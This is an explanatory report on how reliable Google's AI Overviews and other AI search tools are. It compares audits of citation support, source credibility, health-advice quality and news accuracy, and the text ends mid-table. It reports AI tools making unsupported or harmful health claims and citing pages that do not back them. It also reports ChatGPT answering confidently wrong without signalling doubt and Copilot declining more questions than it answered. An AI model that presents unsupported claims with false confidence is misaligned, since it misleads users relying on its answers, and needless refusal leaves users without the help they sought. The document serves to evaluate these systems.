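The judge was a public version of HallOumi, a smaller model than the chatbots usually used for this work. It checked each sentence against overlapping pieces of the page and counted it as supported if any one piece supported it. A paragraph or bullet point passed if at least half of its factual sentences did. By this method, 52.9% of the 12,175 statements that could be checked were unsupported.

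Agnoli and colleagues then corrected this figure because HallOumi was too strict. Two people had checked 100 statements by hand and judged 67 supported. HallOumi had approved 51 of those 67 (76.1%) and three of the 33 they judged unsupported (9.1%).

If *p* is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should approve 76.1% of *p* and 9.1% of the remainder:

0.471 = 0.761*p* + 0.091(1 − *p*)

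The 0.471 on the left is the share of statements that HallOumi approved in the whole audit. Solving the equation gives *p* = 0.567, so about 43% of the statements were unsupported. The correction is based on only 100 statements, so the margin of error is wide, from 31% to 55%.

The figure also covers only statements with a link. Another 4,996 factual statements, about a fifth of everything in the overviews, had no link. Of these and the statements the researchers could check combined, about 40% had a link that supported them.

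The researchers set aside 2,618 more statements because at least one of the pages linked to each statement was unreadable and the others didn't support it. HallOumi's approval rate before the correction was 47%. It would have been 56% if all of these statements had been supported and 39% if none had.

### Why are the results so far apart?

The three audits differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

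| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | Obscure facts from SimpleQA | Health questions |
| Text compared | Full text of every page the overview cites | Highlighted passages, page titles and addresses | Full text of the pages linked from the statement |
| Unreadable pages | Claim usually stays in the count | Whole overview left out | Statement set aside unless another linked page supports it |
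| Judge model | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi++ | HallOumi 8B classifier |
| Statements checked | 98,020 | 4,876 | 12,175 |
| Unsupported | 11.0% | 33% | 52.9%, or about 43% after correction |

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder than the trending searches. Support fell as the health questions became more complex, but only from 52.2% to 46.3%. Leaving out the long questions and those taken from longer conversations raised support by less than three percentage points. The subject doesn't explain the gap either. Health had the best support of all 19 categories in Xu and colleagues' study, at 94.8%, though that category contained only 74 overviews.

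Which pages the judge checks probably matters more. An overview typically cites about eight, and a judge that can look through all of them is much more likely to find support for a claim. Google may well put the link that supports a claim two lines further down, beside the wrong bullet point. The health audit would count that as a failure, while Grok would find the page and approve the claim.

The size of the statements also differs. Oumi had about three claims per overview, while Xu and colleagues had 13. This may be because answers to SimpleQA questions are shorter, but Webb also describes Oumi's check as applying to each sentence. If a sentence contains four facts and the cited page lacks one of them, the unsupported share is 100% when the judge marks the sentence as a whole and 25% when it marks each fact separately.

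The results are more alike for whole overviews. In the trending searches, 42% of the overviews had support for every claim, and in Oumi's test, 39% were both correct and fully supported. The questions and rules differed, so some of this agreement may be luck. But it suggests that overviews often contain at least one unsupported claim, even when 89% of the individual claims have support.

### How much depends on the judge?

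Choosing a judge model also means choosing how strict to be about partial support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared people's judgments of support with those of language models and found that they disagreed mainly about passages that supported only part of a sentence. In the trending searches, most such cases would have been labelled "vague", which counts as support. Counting the vague claims as unsupported would raise the rate of unsupported claims from 11.0% to 15.4%.

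Human judges make mistakes too. In the same comparison, they sometimes overlooked a supporting sentence in the middle or at the end of a passage, and occasionally approved a sentence that the passage didn't support at all. The health audit's correction treats the human verdicts as the truth. The audit's two checkers also judged different sets of statements, so we can't tell how often they would have agreed.

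*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a majority vote among several judges only combines their different thresholds, and that researchers still need reliable reference answers to find out which threshold is right. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judge models and found no statistically clear difference between them in judging factual support. This is only mildly reassuring, because the reference answers came from a panel of six other language-model judgements.

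Specialised judges make plenty of mistakes too. Oumi reports that HallOumi scored 77.2% on its own benchmark, using a measure that reflects both missed errors and false alarms, while an older Gemini model, 1.5 Pro, scored 48.2%. Two careful teams could therefore publish quite different rates for the same overviews if they used different judges.

The choice of judge doesn't account for the whole gap, though. Human checkers in the health audit found 33 of their 100 statements unsupported, still three times the rate in the trending searches. Both academic teams have released their data, so someone could run Grok and HallOumi on the same overviews and pages. Until someone does, the most useful figure depends on how much a reader plans to check. The health audit comes closest to measuring what a reader would find by clicking the link beside a sentence, while the 11% applies to someone willing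 to read every page on the list.

### Did support get worse with Gemini 3?

Oumi found that overviews became more accurate between October 2025 and February 2026, but that more of them contained unsupported claims. The New York Times reported that 37% of the correct answers weren't fully supported in October, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and that the share rose to 56% with Gemini 3.

Webb's chart of the comparison contains the same two numbers, but they are shares of all the answers, including the wrong ones. The newspaper almost certainly took them for shares of the correct answers. The last row of this table makes the conversion:

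| Result for the same 158 questions | Gemini 2, October | Gemini 3, February |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong answer | 11% | 6% |
| Correct answer, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct answer, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |
| Unsupported share of the correct answers | 42% | 60% |

The mistake hardly changes the increase, which is 18 percentage points instead of 19, but both shares were higher than the newspaper reported. In the larger February sample of 1,609 overviews, the share was 57%, so the result for Gemini 3 doesn't depend on the 158 questions alone.

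The size of the increase does depend on them. The 158 questions gave about 141 correct answers in October and 149 in February. With samples that small, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 29 points. This rough range treats the two rounds as separate samples. It would be better to compare each question's results across the two rounds, but Webb's chart doesn't give individual results.

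Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, but that doesn't mean Gemini 3 invents more. An overview counts as unsupported if even one claim isn't supported, so longer overviews do worse even when the individual claims are as good. If each claim has an 80% chance of being supported, 51% of overviews with three claims will be fully supported, but only 41% of those with four. Webb doesn't report whether the overviews got longer.

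Google may also have changed the links. If it highlighted shorter passages in February, HallOumi++ would have had less text to check claims against and would have rejected more of them. Webb offers another possible explanation, that models which reason at length before answering tend to hallucinate more.

Below each overview, Google warns that "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses." The obvious way to check is to follow the links, but in Oumi's February test the highlighted passages were often not enough to confirm the answer. Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, asked in the article reprinted by the Miami Herald, "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" Readers can often find out by reading the rest of the page, which Oumi's judge couldn't do, but that uses up much of the time the overview was supposed to save.

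### Are the cited sites credible?

A page can fully support a claim and still be a bad source, so researchers have rated the sites that overviews cite and compared them with those in the ordinary results. They have reached opposite conclusions.

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found in *The Rise of AI Search* that the overviews linked to significantly fewer high-credibility sites than the ordinary results did, and significantly more low-credibility ones. They ran the same set of searches in 2024 and 2025, eventually covering 243 countries, and looked up the sites in Media Bias/Fact Check, a database that rates news and other media.

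The database covered only about a fifth of the links on either side because it doesn't rate most companies, clubs or hobby sites. Aral and colleagues also combined medium and low ratings into a single "low" group. Medium covers sites that are sometimes inaccurate or not open enough about who runs them, whereas the bottom of the scale includes conspiracy theories. The result may therefore mean only that overviews cite more mediocre sites.

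Xu and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings by experts and ordinary people. Reuters gets 1.0, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The sites cited in overviews averaged 0.732, while all the links on the first page of results averaged 0.611. But most people look only at the top few results, and the overviews' advantage disappears when the comparison is limited to those:

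| Results compared with the overview | Average score of overview links | Average score of results |
|---|---:|---:|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three links | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five links | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten links | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The overview scores vary slightly because each row includes only the searches with a rated site on both sides. The differences for the first three and first five links are too small to matter much to anyone choosing what to read.

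Xu and colleagues' own checks make it unlikely that earlier research reached a different result for the reason they suggest, which is that it sorted sites into broad classes. When they repeated the comparison with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, the database that Aral and colleagues had used, the overviews' sources still scored higher than the whole first page (0.696 versus 0.590).

A more likely reason is that the studies compared overviews with different kinds of results. In the study of trending searches, about half of the first-page links led to social media, video sites and forums, compared with 14% of the links in overviews. These platforms' low scores bring down the average for the page. The gap shrinks to 0.008 on the sites that another set of ratings also covers, presumably because that set leaves out most of the big platforms.

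Aral and colleagues' comparison probably contained far fewer of these links, because they collected their results through SerpApi, a commercial service that supplies Google's results as data. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* used the same service and got about nine ordinary results per search, while the first pages in the study of trending searches had about 32 links. It also found that overviews cited YouTube more often than the ordinary results did. The overviews' sources look good compared with a page full of videos and social media posts, but unremarkable compared with ordinary websites.

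The differences can be small even on politics. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* asked Google what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. Among the sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated, 11.4% of those in overviews had a medium or low rating, compared with 10.6% in the ordinary results. Only 0.5% of those in overviews and 0.2% in the ordinary results were in the lowest group. Overviews cited government sites such as congress.gov less often than the ordinary results did, and cited The New York Times, Politico and the Associated Press more often.

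Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites was largely unrelated to whether the pages supported the claims. A model can get a Reuters article wrong as easily as a blog post, and an article in a respected newspaper doesn't support a claim if it is about something else.

An average can also hide cases where an answer depends on a single unreliable source. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* recorded an overview in December 2025 that declared Jake Paul the winner of his boxing match against Anthony Joshua hours before it was due to start. The overview cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained that result. The other links made the answer look better sourced than it was.

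## How reliable is it on health questions?

AI Overviews nearly always tell people to get help in an emergency, but they leave out much of what doctors think a patient should know. When doctors had listed a specific false or harmful claim to watch for, about one overview in five included it.

These results come from *Does the Citation Matter?*, an audit by Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern University. They took their questions from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). They kept the 3,611 English conversations about health problems and dropped administrative tasks such as writing up a patient's notes. From 16 to 18 September 2026, they sent each question to Google word for word, with the location set to the United States. Google returned an overview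 for 96.4% of them, and 3,474 of the overviews had enough text to grade.

### How a doctor's criteria become a score

Each HealthBench question has its own list of criteria, typically 12, written by physicians. Meeting a criterion adds up to 10 points if it describes something the answer should contain, and subtracts up to 10 if it describes something to avoid. On one question, for example, an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. On another, an answer loses 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

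Suppose the warfarin question also offers 8 points for listing the signs of bleeding, 7 for explaining when to take a late dose and 5 for advising the patient to tell the clinic. (These three criteria are invented.) An overview that only lists the signs of bleeding gets 8 of the 20 available points, or 40%. If it also recommends a double dose, its score falls to zero.

The judge model, GPT-4.1, checked the overviews against 41,180 criteria. The main results were:

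| What GPT-4.1 graded | Overviews | Result |
|---|---:|---:|
| *Share of available points* | | |
| All criteria | 3,474 | 38.2% |
| Accuracy | 3,016 | 54.2% |
| Completeness | 2,922 | 21.6% |
| Communication quality | 1,628 | 64.7% |
| *Share of overviews* | | |
| Made a claim that physicians had flagged as inaccurate or potentially harmful | 2,065 | 22.2% |
| Passed a general check for false information | 861 | 93.4% |
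| Referred people to care with appropriate urgency | 413 | 94.9% |

The number of overviews varies because not every question has every kind of criterion.

### More omissions than errors

HealthBench takes away accuracy points when an answer makes a false or misleading statement, and also when it leaves out a correct fact that the physicians wanted. Omissions accounted for 89% of the points lost, and false or misleading statements for the other 11%, or roughly 5 of every 100 points available. An accuracy score of 54.2% therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of the statements were false.

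Omissions can still do harm, because the completeness criteria cover key steps, caveats and warning symptoms. A parent might, for example, read how to bring down a child's fever without learning which symptoms need a doctor.

The most worrying result, the 22.2%, covers only the 2,065 overviews for which physicians had named a specific claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. About 458 of those overviews made at least one such claim. The figure is therefore not an error rate for all health questions. If none of the other overviews contained anything similar, about 13% of all overviews would have made such a claim. But the other overviews may contain mistakes that no physician listed, and some of the listed claims are inaccurate but not dangerous.

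The overviews did much better on the general check for false information, which 93.4% passed. However, 28% of those contained a claim the physicians had flagged. GPT-4.1 seems to catch more when a criterion specifies what to look for.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness by inserting one medically significant error into each of a set of AI-written answers to HealthBench questions, then having the altered answers graded again. Most often, the score didn't change. Wrong doses were among the errors that the criteria caught least often, presumably because a physician can't list every possible wrong dose in advance. The audit has probably missed some errors of this kind in AI Overviews too.

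### Do overviews take more care when more is at stake?

HealthBench sorts its questions into seven themes. The clinical score in this table combines accuracy and completeness, and the last column covers only the overviews with a flagged claim to check for:

| Theme | Clinical score | Made a flagged claim |
|---|---:|---:|
| Emergency referrals | 62.0% | 13.0% |
| Responding under uncertainty | 47.1% | 27.5% |
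| Adjusting to the user's expertise | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| Giving the right amount of detail | 36.3% | 35.4% |
| Health data tasks | 35.8% | 16.4% |
| Asking for missing context | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| Global health | 19.5% | 18.3% |

Emergencies had the best results in both columns, but about 21 of the 413 overviews assessed on emergency referral failed that criterion. Even one bad answer may cause serious harm in an emergency.

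Agnoli and colleagues grouped the themes by risk and found that clinical scores rose with risk, from 26.7% for low-risk questions to 52.4% for high-risk ones. Most of the high-risk group's lead came from advice to seek care. Without the criteria for that advice, high-risk questions scored 35.9%, a little below the 41.3% for medium-risk ones. Google's systems appear to recognise emergencies, but the scores provide little evidence that they handle the rest of their answers to high-risk questions more carefully.

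The low score for global health may partly reflect the method. Those questions need advice that fits local guidelines, but every search used American settings.

### How much do the scores depend on the grading?

When Agnoli and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 3,000 answers that physicians had also graded, its grades matched the physicians' slightly more closely than the physicians' grades matched one another. But that test used only HealthBench's 34 general criteria, and 85% of the criteria in the audit each applied to only one question. GPT-4.1 may be better or worse at judging those.

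The wording of the criteria also affects the score. In HealthBench Professional, a related set of questions, some criteria give full points for mentioning "at least one of the following". Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split these criteria into separate items and graded the same answers again. Scores on the affected conversations fell by as much as 15.9 percentage points, but the ranking of the six AI models stayed the same. A result like 38.2% is therefore more useful for comparing systems than as a mark out of 100.

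OpenAI designed the criteria for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer than the average overview's 283 words, so short answers are also at a disadvantage. Longer overviews scored only slightly higher, though (a correlation of 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A reader who wanted a quick summary might not need everything the physicians found missing.

HealthBench questions are also much longer than ordinary searches, with a median of 31 words. Many are whole conversations, and the researchers joined the user's messages from each into one query. This could have affected Google's results, so they repeated the analysis using only single questions of up to 44 words. The clinical score barely changed, from 39.3% to 39.6%. That is reassuring, although a 40-word question is still very different from a search like "warfarin missed dose".

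### Why didn't better support mean better answers?

Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well overviews matched their sources and how they scored on accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01), though they had expected closer matches to score higher. Overviews that cited no sources scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those that did.

They suggest three possible reasons. The pages may be out of date or differ from the medical consensus, so repeating them faithfully doesn't improve the answer. Gemini may write mostly from its training and make little use of the pages. Or Google's systems may choose the links only after the model has written the text, as Google's own description suggests. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare Gemini's answers with and without a search, which the audit didn't do.

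Another, more ordinary explanation is that support concerns only what an overview says, while most of the lost points were for what it left out. An overview with two well-sourced sentences and eight missing warnings would have perfect support but a poor score. In Oumi's test, which marked only whether the answer was right, correct overviews had somewhat better support than wrong ones. A more informative test would check whether overviews with poor support make more of the harmful claims that physicians flagged.

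### Riskier questions, fewer sources

Of the 3,481 overviews Google returned, 327 (9.4%) cited no source. The share rose with the risk posed by a wrong answer, from 6.4% for low-risk questions to 8.1% for medium-risk ones and 17.6% for high-risk ones.

Question length explains much of this pattern. Questions that got an overview without sources averaged 73.5 words, while the others averaged 40.5. Among the shorter single questions, the shares for the three risk levels differed much less, at 4.3%, 6.5% and 7.5%. The researchers also excluded links to videos, so some of the overviews they counted as having no source may have cited only a video.

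### Which health sites do overviews cite?

The audit compared the pages cited in each overview with the first five organic results, again leaving out videos. The overviews cited only 44.4% of those top results, even though they usually had more than five sources. They relied more on commercial health publishers and less on hospitals and public health services:

| Website | Share of overview citations | Share of top organic results |
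|---|---:|---:|
| US National Institutes of Health | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| Cleveland Clinic | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Mayo Clinic | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| NHS (UK) | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| WebMD | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Healthline | 1.8% | 1.3% |

A program then checked the pages for six signs of a trustworthy health site, such as references, a date and a statement about funding. Pages cited in the overviews did worse than the top organic results on four of the signs and about equally well on the other two. The largest difference was in whether a page came from a qualified author, a medical reviewer or a recognised institution. On average, 59% of the pages cited in an overview did, and 64% of the top organic results.

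These differences are small, and the top five results are a high standard for comparison. Xu and colleagues also found that the overviews' sources lost their advantage when compared with only the first few links. The signs measure how open a page is about its origins, not whether its advice is sound.

Leaving out videos hides an important source, YouTube. *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*, a study by the search-marketing company SE Ranking, analysed more than 50,000 health searches in Germany and found that overviews cited YouTube more than any other site. eWEEK's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries* reports that YouTube ranked only 11th in organic results.

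YouTube is the most cited source, but it accounts for only 4.43% of all citations, according to TechSpot. Its videos can come from a university hospital or from someone selling supplements, so readers can tell little about the quality of the advice from the platform alone.

### Pregnancy and baby care

Many health searches are everyday questions rather than emergencies. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) studied 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care. (They are a different team from the Hu and colleagues who tested fast-changing facts.) They selected the questions from real Bing searches, reworded some, and typed them all into Google on 8 and 9 April 2025.

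Google showed both an overview and a featured snippet on 322 of the results pages, and the two disagreed on 32.3% of those pages. Direct contradictions were rare, at 1.8%, or about six pages. On 18.7% of pages, the two gave different numbers. For example, baby acne lasts "a few weeks or months" according to the overview, but a few days to a couple of weeks according to the snippet. The remaining disagreements, on 11.8% of pages, were about other details, such as the conditions under which something was safe.

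A disagreement between an overview and a snippet doesn't show which was wrong. One overview warned that feta could be unsafe during pregnancy, while the snippet listed it among the safe foods. Feta made from unpasteurised milk can carry listeria, which can cause a miscarriage, so the overview gave the more cautious answer. On lunch meat, the snippet was more cautious. It said the meat wasn't safe, while the overview called it generally safe but recommended heating it.

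Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets suggested talking to a doctor or another health professional. Many of the questions hardly needed such advice, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that no standard exists for when to include it. Still, 11% is low for a feature that Google says often recommends consulting an expert on medical questions.

The study also found that a question's wording made no statistically clear difference to whether the overview focused on benefits or harms. The researchers compared 118 questions in neutral, "safe" and "unsafe" versions to test the worry that an overview will agree with whatever the question implies.

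They also found 157 overviews that Google had hidden from users in the code of the results pages. About 16% of the hidden overviews largely missed the point of the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones, and the hidden ones often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content. This is much better evidence that Google withholds some overviews after the model has written them than the seven pages in Xu and colleagues' crawl. The filter seems to have worked in these cases.

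### The Guardian's investigation

For an investigation published in January 2026, The Guardian showed overviews on medical subjects to charities and health experts. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* summarises several cases. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and warned that following it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Another overview listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which it isn't. The mental health charity Mind said that some overviews on psychosis and eating disorders could lead people to avoid seeking help.

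Searches for the normal range of liver blood tests brought up lists of numbers that did not account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts feared that someone with liver disease might compare their results with the list, conclude they were healthy and put off further care.

Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the overviews it could assess linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. It later told Gizmodo that its clinicians had found the information "not inaccurate" in many instances (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*, 2026). Both sides could be right about the liver tests, because every number on the list might be correct for somebody while the list still misled the person reading it.

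By 11 January, Google had stopped showing overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and for the same question about "liver function tests". Gizmodo confirmed this two days later. Rewording the search as "lft reference range" still produced an overview at first, but TechCrunch found none a few hours after The Guardian reported the removals, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026).

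Google removed overviews for particular phrases, not for health searches in general, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Eight months later, nearly every question in the Northwestern audit still got an overview.

The Guardian chose its examples, so they can't show how common such advice is. Nobody knows how many people have been harmed by following an overview. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) argues that this harm leaves no record outside the company's platform, so independent researchers can't measure it.

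In an open letter to the minister for AI, British health charities and other organisations call for safety standards for AI-generated health information and for monitoring of its effects on patients. Liver UK (2026) joined the call in November. The letter has 115 signatories, according to Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information*.

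## Do other AI search tools do better?

Some other AI search tools do better on some questions. In the few tests that put the same questions to AI Overviews and to chatbots that search the web, the overviews did about as well or somewhat worse. Most of the error rates people quote for other tools come from tests that didn't include AI Overviews, and the testers counted very different things as errors.

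### Tests that included AI Overviews

In November 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? published a test in which it asked six AI tools 40 questions on subjects such as personal finance, health, travel and legal problems. Its experts rated the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, and combined the ratings into a score out of 100. Perplexity, a search tool that answers in prose, came first with 71, according to National Technology's *Which? research finds AI tools giving ‘inaccurate and risky advice’*. AI Overviews scored 70, Google's Gemini chatbot 69, Microsoft's Copilot 68, ChatGPT 64 and Meta AI 55.

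The test had only 40 questions, so the top four practically tied. A score of 70 also doesn't mean that 30% of the answers were wrong. When Which? tested five of these tools on 15 personal finance questions, it gave up to 20 points for each of five qualities, only one of which was accuracy. Under a scheme like that, an answer could get a tax allowance wrong and still score 80 if it earned full marks for the other four qualities.

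The Washington Post and a group of librarians tested nine AI search tools in August 2025. Google's AI Mode gave the most accurate answers and ChatGPT came second, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Most Accurate Free AI Revealed... ChatGPT Ranks Second, Who Is No.1?* Google's AI Overviews were also among the nine, so they finished behind both.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a more recent test that also included ordinary search results. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that monitors false stories online, took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One claimed that Ukraine had damaged a historic monastery, when Russia had shelled it. For each story they wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. In mid-July they put all 30 questions to six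 chatbots and four search engines, and collected the AI summaries that three of the engines showed.

In NPR's test, the chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time and didn't challenge it at all in 12 of 180 answers (6.7%). On 18 of 120 search engine pages (15%), every relevant link repeated the falsehood (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

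The 62 AI summaries failed more often than the ordinary links, but that total is a poor guide to how Google's summaries perform because it combines three very different products. AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked the story most of the time. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and mostly didn't debunk it. The ordinary links also included results from Yandex, a Russian search engine that NPR left out of the summary count because it rarely shows summaries.

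The chatbots' lead over ordinary search depends on how to count muddled answers, which challenged the story in some places and accepted it in others. About a quarter of the chatbots' answers were muddled or failed completely, compared with 15% of search pages that failed. But a search page needed only one sound link to pass, even if a reader would have had to pick it out from several false ones.

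Google disagreed with the method. It argued that many of the "failed" answers offered useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions.

### The Tow Center's 60%

The most widely quoted error rate for AI search comes from *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025 by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. In February, the center's researchers tested eight AI search tools using excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers. They gave each tool every excerpt and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

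The tools answered more than 60% of the questions incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. They seldom indicated uncertainty. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, but indicated doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Copilot, by contrast, declined more questions than it answered.

A completely correct answer needed the right article, publisher and web address. Grok 3 gave addresses that led to error pages 154 times out of 200, so it could name the right article without its answer counting as completely correct. Some publishers had also blocked the tools from visiting their sites.

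The researchers chose only excerpts that Google's ordinary search could trace to the original article within the first three results. The tools therefore failed at a task that ordinary search could do. This doesn't show that ordinary search is better in general, because the researchers left out any excerpt that Google couldn't trace.

Fortune (2025) summarised the Tow Center's finding as AI search engines being "confidently wrong over 60% of the time when citing news". The figure applies only to citing news, since the Tow Center didn't test AI search in general. It is now mainly of historical interest because the models date from early 2025.

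### The broadcasters' 45%

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), tested four AI assistants on questions about the news. In May and June 2025, members of the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the assistants, in 14 languages. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any slant the assistant had added.

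They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Only 20% of the answers had a significant problem with accuracy. The sourcing problems included claims that the cited page didn't support and answers with no sources. For example, when Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini credited a satirical Radio France programme and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information.

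The wording of the questions may have added to these problems. Each one included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most people wouldn't make. An assistant could therefore give a true answer and still fail for crediting the wrong organisation.

The results also varied widely by subject. 48% of the answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

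The BBC had published a smaller study of its own in February 2025. Between that study and the international one, the share of BBC-judged answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The broadcasters don't seem to have repeated the international study in 2026. In July, the EBU was still citing the 45% figure, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

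### Same-day news in 2026

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they wrote five-option multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News coverage in six languages. They put all 2,100 questions to six models that could search the web. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, answered 69.0% correctly.

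Gemini came last in the broadcasters' study but first in the one by Suzgun and colleagues. Google had released new models in between, but the two studies also scored answers differently. Suzgun and colleagues gave full marks for the right choice whatever the model cited, so they did not count the sourcing problems that had made Gemini's earlier results so bad.

Multiple choice also makes the task easier. With five options, random guessing would score 20%, and the models scored 51–61% even without a web search. On one later day, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% when the models had to write their own answers, as AI Overviews do.

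The small differences at the top of the ranking mean little because Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its pages, which puts companies that respect those limits at a disadvantage. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and GPT-5 in 0.2%.

Suzgun and colleagues attribute 71.5% of the errors to retrieval, meaning that the model either found nothing useful or used a page with different details. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but one model found an English page that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. Hindi had the lowest accuracy of the six languages, at 79.3%.

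This seems to contradict the test of fast-changing facts by Hu and colleagues, in which the models mostly went wrong in using the evidence, but the two studies labeled errors differently. Suzgun and colleagues gave each error a single cause, whereas Hu and colleagues could record both a failed search and a misuse of the evidence. The error about the sailors fits either label, because the search returned the wrong page and the model also failed to notice that the page might be measuring something else.

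### Questions with a false detail

Suzgun and colleagues also changed one detail in some of the American and Canadian questions so that they assumed something untrue. Accuracy had been 88–96% for the four models tested this way. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports that accuracy fell to 70% for Grok 4, 55% for Gemini 3 Pro, 46% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 19% for GPT-5.

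Gemini 3 Pro pointed out the false detail 80% of the time but often still chose a wrong answer. Grok 4 pointed it out only 59% of the time, but its searches often found the right facts anyway.

The chatbots in NPR's test handled false assumptions much better, probably because people had already debunked many of the propaganda stories. No website would have corrected a detail that researchers had just invented. A separate study by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, described by Abu-Fadel, fits this explanation. Models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had covered, but only 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had covered. A chatbot that searches the web can therefore be misled by a data void, much as an AI Overview can.

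### Do chatbots' links support their answers?

The available figures don't suggest that chatbots cite their sources better than AI Overviews do. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, who found that 50–90% of the answers from seven language models weren't fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of the individual statements were unsupported.

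These figures are easy to mix up. Xu and colleagues cite the same study as finding that 50–90% of *statements* lacked full support. That would be a far worse result, because a whole answer fails if even one statement is unsupported.

The more recent *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek donated by 613 people. The records include the pages that each chatbot found but didn't cite, which Google doesn't reveal for overviews. The researchers also ran 1,000 of the donated prompts through newer models from the same companies.

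Between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok matched only pages the chatbot had found but not cited. At least another 15–20% matched nothing it had found and may have come from the model's training. A reader who followed every link would therefore have failed to confirm at least 29% of the claims, compared with 11% in Xu and colleagues' audit of overviews.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. The two teams used different questions and judge models, and some pages had probably changed by the time Amani and colleagues checked old conversations. The uncited pages also suggest that an unsupported claim isn't necessarily invented. ChatGPT found about 43 pages per question and cited about four, so the page behind a true statement could easily be missing from its links.

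*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* also describes an experiment by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that uses retrieval. They found that whether the model added a citation was separate from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

### Why the error rates can't be ranked

It would be tempting to put the Tow Center's 60%, the broadcasters' 45% and Oumi's 9% on one scale and conclude that AI Overviews are the most reliable. But each figure answers a different question:

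| Test | Rate | Task | What counted as an error | If there was no answer | Date of test |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
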